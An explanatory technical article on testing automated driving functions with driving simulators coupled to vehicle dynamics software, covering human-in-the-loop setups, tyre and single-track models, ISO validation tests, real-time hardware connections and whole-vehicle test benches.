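# Driving simulators coupled to vehicle dynamics software for testing automated driving functions

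## What the method tests and why a person is in the loop

A driving simulator coupled to vehicle dynamics software lets a person drive a car that exists only as a computer model. The person sits at a real steering wheel and pedals. The vehicle dynamics model uses their positions, along with the properties of the tyres and the road, to calculate how the car would move. Screens, loudspeakers and, in some installations, a moving platform present that motion to the person. Engineers traditionally use such simulators to judge ride and handling, but now also use them to test automated driving functions, meaning software that steers, brakes or accelerates the car, from lane keeping assistance up to driving without supervision. The function runs inside the simulation, and the engineers record how the person reacts to it and what they think of it, often before any prototype exists.

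### One lane keeping test

*Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 22 professional drivers. They tried two steering functions, both advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), in a real car on a proving ground and then in a simulator at Kempten University of Applied Sciences in Germany. One function, lane departure avoidance, steers only when the car comes close to a lane marking. The other, lane keeping assist, steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane.

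In a run with the departure avoidance function, the driver travels along a straight road at 90 km/h and lets the car drift towards the marking. The steering input goes to CarMaker, a commercial simulation program by the German company IPG Automotive, which uses a model of the car that the drivers used on the proving ground. CarMaker calculates the car's new position, heading and speed. The function, which uses the same C code as the real car's control unit, detects that the car is about to leave its lane and calculates a steering correction. An actuator loads the steering rack with the force that the simulated front wheels would exert, so the driver feels the steering wheel pull. Eight more actuators move the cockpit, and seven projectors show the road across a 250-degree field of view. The driver gives way to the pull, helps it or resists it, which changes the steering input to CarMaker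 again.

Each cycle of this loop is short. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, built a smaller rig around CarMaker in which a lane keeping controller issued a new steering command every 10 milliseconds. A car at 90 km/h travels 25 cm in that time. A recording of somebody's driving cannot replace the person, because after the first correction the recorded movements no longer match the car's position. dSPACE, a supplier of test rigs for control units, notes that many rigs use synthetic or recorded inputs and so lack this interaction between person and car.

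### CarMaker and its alternatives

IPG Automotive's *CarMaker* combines a vehicle model with models of the road, the traffic and a driver. The driver model can steer when no person is present. The company says on its product page that users can replace every component of the vehicle model with their own models or with real hardware. This flexibility is why the program is used in so many kinds of test.

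It has several competitors. CARLA is an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people drove in it with a gaming wheel, pedals and three 50-inch screens. SCANeR Studio is a commercial package that runs the cabin and motion platform in *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026). VI-CarRealTime supplies the car model for a simulator at the McMaster Automotive Resource Centre, which appears in *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023). In Siemens' *The driving simulator that puts you in the loop*, Simcenter Amesim helps simulate the vehicle and Prescan provides the traffic. The real-time version of Mechanical Simulation's CarSim accepts a driver's steering and pedal inputs.

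### When a person is needed

Whether a test needs a person depends on what the function leaves for a person to do. Engineers usually describe this with the six levels of driving automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). For testing, the levels fall into three groups, which SAE International's *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021) describes by what the person in the driver's seat must do. At levels 0 to 2 the person must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. At level 3 the person must drive when the function requests it, and at levels 4 and 5 the function makes no such request.

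Lane keeping is hard to place on this scale. SAE International excludes systems that intervene only for a moment, because they don't perform any part of the driving on a sustained basis, while Wei and colleagues put both of their functions at level 2. The label matters little for the test, since the driver stays responsible either way. It matters more that a level describes the role the designers intend for the person, which may not be what the person does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Without a human in the simulation, testers have to assume how well people will fill that role.

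When an automated function needs supervision, the driver and the software often act on the same steering wheel. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants in a simulator repeatedly overtook on a two-way road with oncoming traffic. In one condition, haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could apply torque to the wheel at the same time, and the car followed the combined effect. Testing the software alone cannot reproduce that effect, because part of the torque comes from the driver.

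At level 3, the weak point is the handover from the system to the driver. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, point out that the driver may be busy with something else and must still regain control if the system fails. Drivers may also misunderstand what the system can do. Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise from a function's limits or its use, distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse, such as overconfidence in what the system can do, can itself trigger hazardous behaviour by the system. Indirect misuse, such as tiredness or mobile phone use, leaves the driver less able to prevent harm.

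*Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) turns one such case into a test procedure with CarMaker and a Logitech gaming wheel. The simulated car is changing lanes on a highway when it reaches a stretch with missing lane markings, and its camera can no longer locate the lane. A warning comes 6.04 seconds into the run and a takeover request at 7.96 seconds. The procedure counts it as misuse if the driver takes over more than 1.77 seconds after the request, or then turns the wheel too far or not far enough. Finally, it assesses controllability, the likelihood that a driver can cope when the function fails or reaches its limit. The driver has coped if the takeover succeeds and the car stays in its lane.

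People may also dislike a function that works as specified. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 customer survey in which only 19.3% of respondents felt safe using lateral guidance systems. This problem remains at higher levels of automation, because a passenger in a driverless car can still object to how it brakes.

In much other testing, a person would only slow things down. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) describes driving software trained to catch a car whose rear tyres have lost grip and steer it past obstacles. The software succeeded in 81.8% of 500 randomised CarMaker runs. A human driver took part only beforehand, to supply training examples, and succeeded in about 15% of runs when the skid and the obstacles came as a surprise. Some functions that work alongside a driver can also be tested without one. The standard test for electronic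 stability control prescribes the steering movement, so a computer can perform it, and IPG Automotive reports that the carmaker PSA has released stability control systems on the basis of CarMaker tests since 2011.

A good driver model extends the range of such unattended tests, within limits. Kim and colleagues fitted a steering controller to each of two drivers. On three bends held back from the fitting, each controller's path differed from its driver's by 10 to 18 cm (root mean square). They leave driver acceptance to future tests with people. A driver model also reacts only in the ways its programmers gave it, so it is poorly suited to discovering a misunderstanding that nobody had thought of.

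### Software, hardware, vehicle and human in the loop

Engineers name these tests after the part of the real system they include. In a software-in-the-loop test, the function's real code runs inside the simulation without its real control unit, as the lane keeping code did at Kempten. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real component, usually a control unit, to a simulated car. The component receives the signals it would receive on the road, and its outputs control the simulated car. *FaultGene* (2026) describes such a setup without a human driver. The driving software runs on its own small NVIDIA computer, receives camera images from CARLA and returns control commands 100 times a second.

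In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a complete real car on a test bench or an empty track reacts to simulated traffic. As early as 2009, Gietelink, Ploeg and colleagues used a laboratory that held a full-size car (*Development of a driver information and warning system*). Some benches have robots that work the pedals and steering wheel, so a vehicle-in-the-loop test does not always involve a human driver.

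Human-in-the-loop, or driver-in-the-loop, means that a real person reacts to the simulation and the simulation reacts to the person. It can be combined with all the other in-the-loop types rather than being a further stage after them. With IPG Automotive's *Driver-in-the-Loop*, users can put a person into any CarMaker simulation, using anything from a USB steering wheel on a desk to a moving simulator. A control unit needs the right electrical signals, whereas a person needs sights, sounds and forces, which IPG Automotive's *Virtual Reality in the Driving Simulator* describes as much harder to supply.

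Kim and colleagues used one rig with both human drivers and a controller. Two people first drove the CarMaker car with a force-feedback wheel. The controller, running on separate control hardware, then took their place and turned the same wheel by motor, while CarMaker received the measured wheel angle. The wheel followed the controller's commands about 130 milliseconds late, a delay that a pure software test would have missed. The delay did little harm here, as the car's deviation from its predicted path was less than 1 cm greater than with an ideal wheel.

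Other researchers use "hardware-in-the-loop" more loosely. Strictly, the term requires a real component under test. Lee and Kong apply it to a physical steering wheel attached to CarMaker, but they were testing their driving software, and the wheel only carried out its commands. The success rate was 78.2% with the wheel and 81.8% without it, a difference small enough to be chance given 500 runs of each. The comparison gives some information about how a steering actuator responds, but it doesn't test whether the software would run on a car's control unit. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* also uses the term loosely, for runs on a full driving simulator with a 210-degree screen and an active steering wheel, seat and seat belt. In such papers, it is worth checking which part was real and whether a person was driving.

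### Validating the function and validating the simulator

"Validation" can mean checking whether the function does its job, such as keeping the car in its lane, or checking whether the simulator gives the same result as a real car would. Lee and Kong's figures show how much the first can depend on the second. Their 81.8% success rate was for a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and it fell to 37% when they lowered the simulated friction by a fifth and changed nothing else. An error of that size in the road model would make the assessment of an unchanged function badly wrong.

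Wei and colleagues checked the functions and validated the simulator in separate steps. Before the drivers' trials, they checked the functions by measuring when and where each one intervened, how far the car strayed, and how strong the steering torque was, and comparing the results from offline simulation with those from runs on the driving simulator. They then used the drivers' ratings from the car and from the simulator to validate the simulator.

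A simulator has absolute validity for a measurement if it gives the same value as a real car, to sufficient accuracy. It has relative validity if the values differ but the direction or ranking of effects is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers in a real car take over after an average of 1.5 seconds when prompted by a voice and 1.7 seconds when prompted by a chime. A simulator that also gives 1.5 and 1.7 seconds has absolute validity for takeover time. One that gives 1.9 and 2.2 seconds has relative validity. Engineers using the second simulator would still correctly choose the voice, so relative validity is enough for choosing between designs. But both designs would fail Patel and Jung's limit of 1.77 seconds in that simulator and pass it in the car, so testing against a fixed limit requires absolute validity.

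A simulator result transfers to the road only if the model moves like the car, drivers behave as they would on the road, and they judge the function the same way. Researchers call these conditions physical, behavioural and subjective validity. An accurate model does not guarantee the other two. Wei and colleagues regard validated models of the car and the track as mandatory, but warn that the screen, the actuators and the method of moving the platform also affect what drivers perceive. Drivers in their study rated the departure avoidance function as weaker in the simulator than in the car, although the code was identical. Behavioural validity can also fail on its own, for instance if the simulator makes the driver feel sick.

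How much of this a study needs depends on its question. Unattended runs like Lee and Kong's need only a faithful model of the car and its surroundings. A study of takeover times also needs drivers to react as they would on the road. Slightly artificial steering feel is acceptable there if it doesn't change their reactions, but it is not acceptable in a study of comfort. Wei and colleagues add that behavioural and subjective validity are always specific to a question or driving task, so a simulator validated for lane keeping on a straight road still has to be validated for an emergency takeover.

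## How the software computes the car's motion

The vehicle dynamics model calculates the car's motion in short time steps. Each step starts from the car's current position, heading, speed and yaw rate (the rate at which it turns about its vertical axis). The software reads the steering angle, the pedal positions, and the height and friction of the road under each wheel. It then calculates each tyre's slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. The slip angle largely determines how hard the tyre pushes sideways. The sum of the tyre forces divided by the car's mass gives its acceleration, and the sum of their turning effects divided by its moment of inertia gives the change in yaw rate. The software numerically integrates these accelerations over the step to get the new speeds, and uses those to calculate the new position. It sends the results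 to the screens, the moving platform, the steering wheel and the automated driving function.

Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, measured a 2011 Nissan Leaf in enough detail to calculate one step of its motion. Suppose the car is travelling straight ahead at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when its front wheels suddenly turn by 1°. The front tyres push sideways with about 1,220 N, while the rear tyres do not push yet. The 1,590 kg car therefore accelerates sideways at 0.77 m/s², and its yaw rate starts to increase at 28°/s². After a one-millisecond step, the yaw rate is 0.028°/s. Over the following steps, the rear tyres also begin to slip and push, and the yaw rate settles at about 3.8°/s.

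Each step must take less time to compute than the time it represents, or the simulated car would lag behind the person driving it. The race car model in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) advances by 0.8 milliseconds per step, and a laptop processor computes each step in about 0.095 milliseconds.

### The single-track model

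The single-track model, or bicycle model, merges the two wheels of each axle into one wheel on the car's centreline. For small steering angles and a constant forward speed v, its equations are:

α₁ = δ − (u + a·r)/v and α₂ = (b·r − u)/v

F₁ = C₁·α₁ and F₂ = C₂·α₂

du/dt = (F₁ + F₂)/m − v·r

dr/dt = (a·F₁ − b·F₂)/I

The index 1 stands for the front axle and 2 for the rear. The front wheels point at an angle δ, and the car moves sideways at speed u with yaw rate r. The axles have slip angles α₁ and α₂, sideways forces F₁ and F₂, and cornering stiffnesses C₁ and C₂, which are the forces they produce per radian of slip. They lie at distances a and b from the centre of gravity. The car has mass m and moment of inertia I about the vertical axis.

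In a steady turn, u and r no longer change. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the yaw-rate gain, the yaw rate per unit of steering angle:

r/δ = v/(L + K·v²), where K = (m/L)·(b/C₁ − a/C₂)

L is the wheelbase, a + b. K describes understeer. If it is positive, the front tyres need more slip than the rear ones, and the car turns less sharply than it would from steering geometry alone. For L = 2.7 m, v = 25 m/s and K = 0.0025 s²/m, the gain is 25/4.2625, or about 5.87 per second, so one degree of steering at the front wheels turns the car at about 5.87 degrees per second. A model without tyre slip, in which K is zero, would give 9.26.

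Raising K by 10% lowers the gain by about 3.5%, to 5.66. At 10 m/s the same error would lower it by less than 1%, so the error can easily go unnoticed in a slow test. Errors in the tyre data can have a larger effect, because K is the difference between a front term and a rear term. The Leaf's cornering stiffnesses, 70,000 N/rad at the front and 106,000 N/rad at the rear, give a K of about 0.0063 s²/m. If the front value were 10% too low, K would rise by 23% and the gain at 25 m/s would fall by 12%.

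### The tyre formula

A constant cornering stiffness works only at small slip angles. Friction limits how hard a tyre can push, so the force levels off as the slip angle grows and may then fall. Most detailed models describe this with Pacejka's Magic Formula:

F = D·sin(C·arctan(B·α − E·(B·α − arctan(B·α))))

Engineers fit the coefficients of the Magic Formula tyre model to measured forces instead of deriving them from the physics of rubber. D is the greatest force the tyre can produce, equal to the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. The product B·C·D is the slope of the force curve at zero slip, which is the cornering stiffness. C sets the shape of the curve, and E adjusts how it bends near the peak.

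With Aertssen and colleagues' coefficients for the Leaf's front tyre, the straight line is close to the Magic Formula at small slip angles but far too high at large ones. Under a load of 4,250 N, the tyre can produce at most 4,335 N of sideways force. At a slip angle of 2°, the Magic Formula gives about 1,180 N and the straight line 1,210 N, which is close enough for most purposes. At 8°, the formula gives 3,430 N, while the straight line gives 4,850 N, more than the tyre can produce at any angle.

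### What a full model adds

A full model treats the four wheels separately and lets the body heave, pitch and roll. Sagmeister and colleagues' race car model has 14 degrees of freedom: six for the body and two for each wheel (vertical travel and spin). Springs, dampers, anti-roll bars and suspension geometry determine how much load each tyre carries at each moment. The model also includes aerodynamic forces, the engine and brakes, and the delay of the steering actuator.

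A tyre's grip does not rise in proportion to its load. In a bend, load moves from the inner tyres to the outer ones. Moving half of the inner tyre's load across reduces the axle's maximum sideways force by almost 4%, based on the Leaf's front-tyre coefficients. The single-track model cannot represent this loss because it has only one tyre per axle.

Steering and suspension parts also flex under load, which engineers call compliance. A tyre rig does not measure compliance, so Aertssen and colleagues scaled the tyre curves to account for it. The Leaf's front tyres were about 2.4 times as stiff on the rig as the front axle appeared to be when the car was driving, but the rear figures differed by only 4%. With the unscaled rig values, K would come out slightly negative and the modelled car would oversteer, whereas the real Leaf understeers.

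### Measuring the parameters

Some parameters need only simple equipment. Aertssen and colleagues put a scale under each of the Leaf's wheels to find its mass and the position of its centre of gravity between the axles. They then lifted the front axle to several angles and calculated the height of the centre of gravity from the change in load at the rear. They put the front wheels on turntables and found that the steering wheel turns 17.3° for each degree at the road wheels. To estimate the cornering stiffnesses, they calculated slip angles and forces from the car's measured motion and fitted a straight line to the samples with slip angles up to 2°. They took the moment of inertia from an earlier study of a similar Leaf.

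CarMaker needs more inputs. For the concept race car in *Modelling and Simulation of Key Vehicle Dynamics Parameters*, these include spring and damper characteristics, mass distribution, tyre properties and the powertrain. Teams rarely measure every input. In *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model*, Salaani, Rao and colleagues (2021) modelled a medium-duty truck for the US road safety agency NHTSA with dSPACE's commercial vehicle models. They measured its mass and steering ratio, but took the height of its centre of gravity and its moments of inertia from a different truck. They measured none of the suspension properties, so they started with those of a similar model and adjusted them where the simulated motion disagreed with the track data. Sagmeister and colleagues had no tyre data for their race car, so they started with a high-performance road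 tyre and tuned it until the simulated car behaved like the real one in the recordings.

After such tuning, a good match is weaker evidence, because errors in two parameters can cancel out in the manoeuvre used for fitting but not in others. Salaani and colleagues therefore prefer independently measured, unadjusted parameters.

### ISO 19364 and ISO 19365

The standard check for steady cornering in passenger-car simulations is ISO 19364, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016). Engineers drive the real car at least three times, either around a circle of fixed radius or at constant speed with varying steering. In one version, a robot turns the steering wheel at no more than 13.5° per second until the car reaches a limit. Engineers repeat the test in simulation, then plot steering-wheel angle, sideslip angle (the angle between the car's heading and its direction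 of travel) and roll angle against lateral acceleration. They draw a tolerance band around each simulated curve, and the model passes if the measured data fall inside. ISO allows users to adapt the inputs to actual test conditions, such as road friction, but forbids manipulating them to improve the match.

Each tolerance has a fixed part and a part proportional to the value, as Salaani and colleagues list them:

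| Quantity | Fixed part | Proportional part |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration | 0.1 m/s² | 6% |
| Steering-wheel angle | 5° | 3% |
| Sideslip angle | 0.3° | 4% |
| Roll angle | 0.2° | 2% |

At a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² and a steering-wheel angle of 100°, the tolerances are therefore 0.34 m/s² and 8°. The standard combines the two into one band that follows the curve.

ISO 19365 covers a harsher test, the sine with dwell, which regulators use for electronic stability control. ISO (2016) recommends it only for models that have already passed ISO 19364. The car coasts from 80 km/h while a robot steers one way and then the other in a 0.7 Hz sine wave, holding the wheel still for half a second at the second peak. The robot steers further in each successive run. Engineers compare the simulated and real cars at a few specified points in each run. Salaani and colleagues report tolerances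 of ±15% for the first peak in yaw rate and ±25% for the second. The model has to reproduce the drop in tyre force at high slip angles, as well as when and in what order stability control brakes the wheels. ISO 22140 (ISO, 2021) covers other quick steering movements, using steps, pulses, sine waves and random inputs.

*Modeling and Validation of a Complex Vehicle Dynamics Model* uses another program, CarMaker, as the reference in three driving scenarios. This comparison can reveal programming mistakes but not errors that both programs share, so it does not replace a test with a real car.

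### How closely models match real vehicles

Salaani and colleagues compared the dSPACE truck model with the real truck in three kinds of test. In the first, the truck drove at 48 km/h while the steering angle slowly increased. Up to a lateral acceleration of 0.5 g, at least 95% of the errors were below 0.27 m/s² for lateral acceleration, 1.1 degrees per second for yaw rate and 0.23° for roll angle. The steering response stayed within the ISO 19364 band up to about 5.2 m/s², although ISO wrote that band for cars. In the braking tests, which used real brake hardware connected to the model, the simulated truck stopped in 15.7 m from 48 km/h and 73.3 m from 97 km/h, compared with averages of 15.8 m and 74.1 m for the real truck. The third test, a tight bend called a J-turn, gave similar results in simulation and on the track up to about 55 km/h.

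The first test also shows that testing at one speed can make a model look more accurate than it is. The simulated yaw-rate gain was 2.57 per second against a measured 2.55, yet the simulated understeer was 13% too low. According to the steady-turn formula, if K stays constant, an understeer error of that size changes the gain by only 2% at 48 km/h but by 5% at 90 km/h.

More recent comparisons concern position, which matters most to a function that has to stay in its lane. Aertssen and colleagues started three single-track models from the Leaf's measured state and let each predict the next five seconds. On a circle with a radius of about 23 m, the lateral position errors (root mean square) were:

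| Lateral acceleration | No tyre slip | Straight-line tyres | Magic Formula tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 m | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.21 m | 0.30 m | 0.34 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.94 m | 0.46 m | 0.68 m |

The more sophisticated tyre model did worse at 6 m/s², where it should have had an advantage. Aertssen and colleagues attribute this to the omission of steering flexibility and to the identified tyre parameters, including an assumed friction level that may not have matched the road. In *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025), a model without suspension stayed within 45 cm of a real car's path in one comparison on a racetrack and within 61 cm in a high-speed turn.

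Sagmeister and colleagues tested their full model by running the same control software in the simulation and in a driverless race car that lapped Monza at up to 267 km/h, then comparing how far each car strayed from its target path. On average, the largest deviation in the full model differed from the real car's by about 0.1 m. With a single-track model or simpler tyres, the difference was 0.3 to 0.4 m, or more than 40%. The full model was accurate partly because it had been tuned to data recorded in the same race. All but one of the models tended to predict smaller deviations than the real car's, which would make the control software look better than it was.

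### Where the agreement breaks down

A lateral acceleration of about 0.5 g is a common boundary. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) compares several models with a real car and finds that errors rise with lateral acceleration and follow a different pattern above that level. In the truck tests, the real vehicle became unstable at about 0.5 g and spun inwards when steering right, but not when steering left. The model behaved the same way in both directions. Salaani and colleagues suggest that uneven loading, suspension and tyre effects, which they had not modelled, may explain the difference.

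Near the limit of grip, friction matters more than almost anything else. Sagmeister and colleagues found that 10% less tyre grip changed the result over 18 times as much as any of their simplifications. In gentle driving, a model with the wrong grip can still look accurate. If a wet road halved the friction under the Leaf's front tyre and left the tyre's initial stiffness unchanged, the force at a slip angle of 2° would fall by only 7%, but the force at 8° would fall by 40%. A dry lane-keeping test would therefore provide little evidence of how the model performs in an emergency swerve in the rain. The effect of friction near the limit also explains why the success rate in Lee and Kong's tests could collapse when they lowered the simulated friction by a fifth.

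Tyres change with wear between the rig and the track, and even during a test series. ISO warns that such differences are hard to account for. Salaani and colleagues point out that repeated runs at the limit would make the statistics more reliable but can also alter the tyres.

The shape of the road matters even in ordinary driving. In *TerrainForge* (2026), the error in the car's pitch angle on held-out real-road recordings was 1.03° with a flat road and about 0.25° with the recovered road profile. Adding a suspension model to that profile did not improve the result further. A sideways slope, or crossfall, also affects steering. By the single-track equations, the example car with K = 0.0025 s²/m would drift more than half a metre downhill over 100 m on a 2% crossfall if the driver held the steering straight. A lane keeping function has to correct that drift on the real road but not on a flat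 simulated track, such as the one in the Kempten study, which lacked the real track's bank.

### Why a model can pass and still mislead

A steady-cornering test does not check some parameters. The moment of inertia I does not appear in the yaw-rate gain, and ISO notes that it has no effect under steady conditions. Dampers and the short delay before a tyre builds up force also have no effect. A model whose moment of inertia is 30% too high could therefore pass ISO 19364. If a lane departure function then made a sudden correction, the yaw rate would at first build up 23% too slowly, and the driver might blame the function for the sluggish response.

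A simulation can also be accurate overall and still have errors that a person would notice. The simulated truck's stopping distances were within about 1% of the real ones, but its deceleration at individual moments was much less accurate. To cover 95% of the errors in the 48 km/h test, the tolerance would have to be about 2.1 m/s². Salaani and colleagues conclude that the brake model may be unsuitable for judging comfort. Ride comfort needs its own comparison with road measurements. Baiskaran's *Ride Comfort Simulation in IPG CarMaker* sets up such a comparison on smooth and badly maintained roads with three damper settings.

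The ISO tests also prescribe the steering in advance, whereas an automated driving function reacts to the car's motion. Small errors in the simulated motion can therefore affect the function's next command, and Sagmeister and colleagues warn that tests with prescribed inputs do not show how the function and the vehicle model will behave together. In their results, leaving out the actuator delays barely affected the largest deviation from the target path, but it changed how the deviation developed around the lap. That effect did not weaken in gentle driving, where lane keeping functions operate. To find such errors, engineers need to run the same function in the simulation and in the real car, and compare the quantities they will use to judge it.

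## How real controls, control units and cars are connected

A vehicle dynamics model on its own can run at any speed the computer allows, but it must run in real time once engineers connect a person, a control unit or a whole car. Which faults a test can reveal depends on how much of the real car they connect. Each connection also adds some delay.

### Real-time execution

A real-time simulation advances in steps of fixed length. The computer calculates each step, sends out the results and waits until the next step is due. It must wait because a 30-second test with real hardware has to take exactly 30 seconds, according to CarSim's *HIL Real-Time (RT) Support*.

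Different parts of a simulator run at different rates. In the Kempten simulator described in *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (Böhle, Schick and Müller, 2025), one computer calculates the CarMaker vehicle model, the road and the tyres 1,000 times a second. Another controls the moving platform 2,000 times a second, and the steering hardware exchanges data with the simulation up to 8,000 times a second. The projectors refresh 240 times a second, so the vehicle model runs about four steps for each picture.

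When the driver turns the wheel, the steering hardware sends the new angle to the computer over EtherCAT, an industrial network for closely timed machine control. The automated driving function sends its steering correction to the power steering. If the function runs on a real control unit, the correction travels over CAN, the data bus that control units in most cars share. The force on the steering rack goes back to the steering hardware, and the car's position goes to the computers that draw the picture. Many simulators also use UDP, a network protocol that does not resend lost packets, which is tolerable because a newer value soon replaces the lost one.

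When a calculation misses its deadline, the real-time system described in MathWorks' *Troubleshoot Overloaded CPU from Executing Real-Time Application* usually stops the simulation. Engineers can instead allow a certain number of these overruns, in which case the late step finishes and the next one starts late. A driver would hardly notice a delay of one millisecond, but a control unit that monitors its incoming messages may register a fault. Common causes of overruns are a slow computer, an overly complex model, too short a time step, and input and output cards that respond too slowly.

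Some simulations have no strict deadlines. In *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop*, Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues (2022) ran one in which the traffic simulation and the driving function each ran at its own pace. Over 12 repetitions of the same run, the simulated car's position along the road had an average standard deviation of 0.60 m, compared with 0.35 m for a real car. They attribute the scatter to the vehicle model sometimes taking too long to supply a new position, which could make the controller accelerate abnormally to catch up.

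### From a gaming wheel to a real steering system

A gaming wheel measures the driver's inputs well. In *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) connected three Logitech G29 wheels and a cabin simulator to the same traffic to test software that drives vehicles in a platoon. The G29 turns through 900°, like the wheel of a real car, in 65,535 steps of about 0.014° each. This is ample for recording when and how far a driver steers, and Patel and Jung needed to record little more than that in their misuse study.

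The weakness of a gaming wheel is that the force the driver feels comes from a motor and its software instead of a car's steering system. A stronger motor does not solve this. The Cologne simulator in *Development of a 6-DoF Driving Simulator with an Open-Source Architecture* (2025) uses the front half of a Kia, including its steering column and accelerator pedal. A sim-racing motor, connected by USB, supplies up to 25 Nm of steering torque. The Kempten researchers' reference car needs only about 0.29 Nm per degree around the straight-ahead position, so this is plenty. But the rig has no real power steering system, so testers cannot use it to find out how a lane keeping function's command would feel through one.

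The Kempten rig applies the simulated tyre forces to a real steering system, complete from the steering wheel to the rack. The power steering's own control unit then adds its assistance, and the driver feels the combined result. Böhle, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators*, note that the control unit's software has a substantial influence on steering feel, yet most purely computed steering models greatly simplify it. They compared their rig with the real car:

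| Characteristic | Real car | Steering rig |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness around straight ahead | 0.29 Nm per degree | 0.29 Nm per degree |
| Friction | 1.03 Nm | 0.99 Nm |
| Hysteresis in steering-wheel angle | 7.95° | 7.76° |
| Bandwidth of torque caused by the road | 17.4 Hz | 17.4 Hz |

Hysteresis is the difference in wheel angle between turning one way and turning back. Bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency at which forces from the road reach the driver's hands without much loss.

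Road vibrations are harder to reproduce. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the simulated rack forces were weaker than the real ones, so Böhle and colleagues added forces recorded in the real car on the same road. This requires a car that has already been built. The rig reproduces nothing above 30 Hz, so for their 2025 study the researchers attached vibration units to the steering column and cabin to supply engine and wheel vibrations between 30 and 100 Hz. In 33 valid sets of ratings, these vibrations strongly affected how drivers judged the steering feedback, while a more detailed tyre model made much less difference.

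With a real steering system, engineers can test whether the power steering carries out the driving function's steering corrections and how it interacts with the function. IPG Automotive's *Steering-in-the-Loop* also lists calibration of the power steering's control unit and fail-safe tests as uses of its rig.

### Real control units

Engineers can also move the function from the simulation computer to its production control unit, where they can find faults caused by limited computing power, message timing or the unit's reaction to a broken connection. The unit also needs messages from the car's other control units, so the simulation has to generate them (restbus simulation). Changing the function takes longer in this setup. *From Code to Road* (2026) notes that in cars with many separate control units, engineers have to load new software onto each unit they change.

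The control unit also needs information about its surroundings. Engineers can bypass the sensor by injecting an object list, which contains the positions and speeds of nearby road users, or they can stimulate real sensors by placing a screen in front of a camera or sending artificial echoes to a radar. An object list is enough to test the function's decisions, but only stimulating real sensors can reveal that a camera has failed to recognise a pedestrian.

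### A whole car on a test bench

On a test bench, the car's drivetrain, brakes, steering and control units work together while the car stands still. A bench needs less space than a track and offers more repeatable conditions.

*Testing of ADAS Functions on a Steerable ViL Full Vehicle Test Bench* (Rautenberg, Piecha and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint study by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and IPG Automotive with a series-production Ford Kuga. The researchers removed the tyres and connected each wheel hub to a separate load machine. CarMaker calculated the forces the tyres would have produced. Further motors acted on the steering at the front axle, so the car could steer without changes to its steering system, which most benches do not allow.

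The Kuga's functions rely on radar, a camera and ultrasonic sensors, and the researchers provided simulated input for each in a different way. They bypassed the radar by feeding an object list into the car's data bus. A second camera, identical to the car's own, sat in the boot and filmed a screen showing the simulated road. Extra ultrasonic sensors, also in the boot, received artificial signals directly. The tests therefore used the production versions of the functions, but provide little evidence of what the car's sensors would detect on a real road.

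In one test, the researchers activated adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assist and road sign recognition together. The Kuga approached a slower virtual car, adapted to its changing speed and followed the road. Emergency braking also worked when the Kuga approached a stationary virtual car at 25 km/h. The researchers did not test higher speeds because hard braking puts heavy mechanical loads on the bench.

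Rautenberg and colleagues compared only the parking assist with real manoeuvres, and the results did not match. The manoeuvre started, but the car aborted it because the bench could not turn the wheels far enough. The steering angle also followed a different curve, which they attribute to the simulated torque that turns the wheels back towards straight ahead. At parking speeds, the forces on a turning tyre are much harder to calculate.

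The Kuga's body also stayed still, so its acceleration sensors registered no braking or cornering while its wheels slowed and turned. Control units can treat such a mismatch as implausible and disable a function. Rautenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that engineers can validate production assistance functions on the bench. Their results show only that the functions ran there, since the study has no road comparison for cruise control, lane keeping or emergency braking.

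In 2018, Riedmaier, Nesensohn and colleagues, in *Validation of X-in-the-Loop Approaches for Virtual Homologation of Automated Driving Functions*, compared three ways of testing a function that keeps a distance from the car ahead. They tested a Kia Soul on a proving ground, on an AVL roller test bench and in pure simulation. They recorded the leading car's movements on the proving ground and replayed them in the other two tests, so the function always had to respond to the same movements. All three tests bypassed the distance sensor.

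The Kia's speed on the proving ground had a correlation of 0.9994 with its speed on the bench and 0.9974 with the simulated speed. These correlations are weak evidence of accuracy, because any car that follows the same leader will produce a similar speed curve. The distance to the leading car is a stricter test. Its standard deviation reached 0.81 m between the proving ground and the bench, and 1.46 m between the proving ground and the simulation. For two values, the standard deviation is the difference divided by √2, so the largest differences were about 1.1 m and 2.1 m. Across five bench runs of the same scenario, the standard deviation reached 1.08 m, partly because the automatic gearbox changed gear at different moments.

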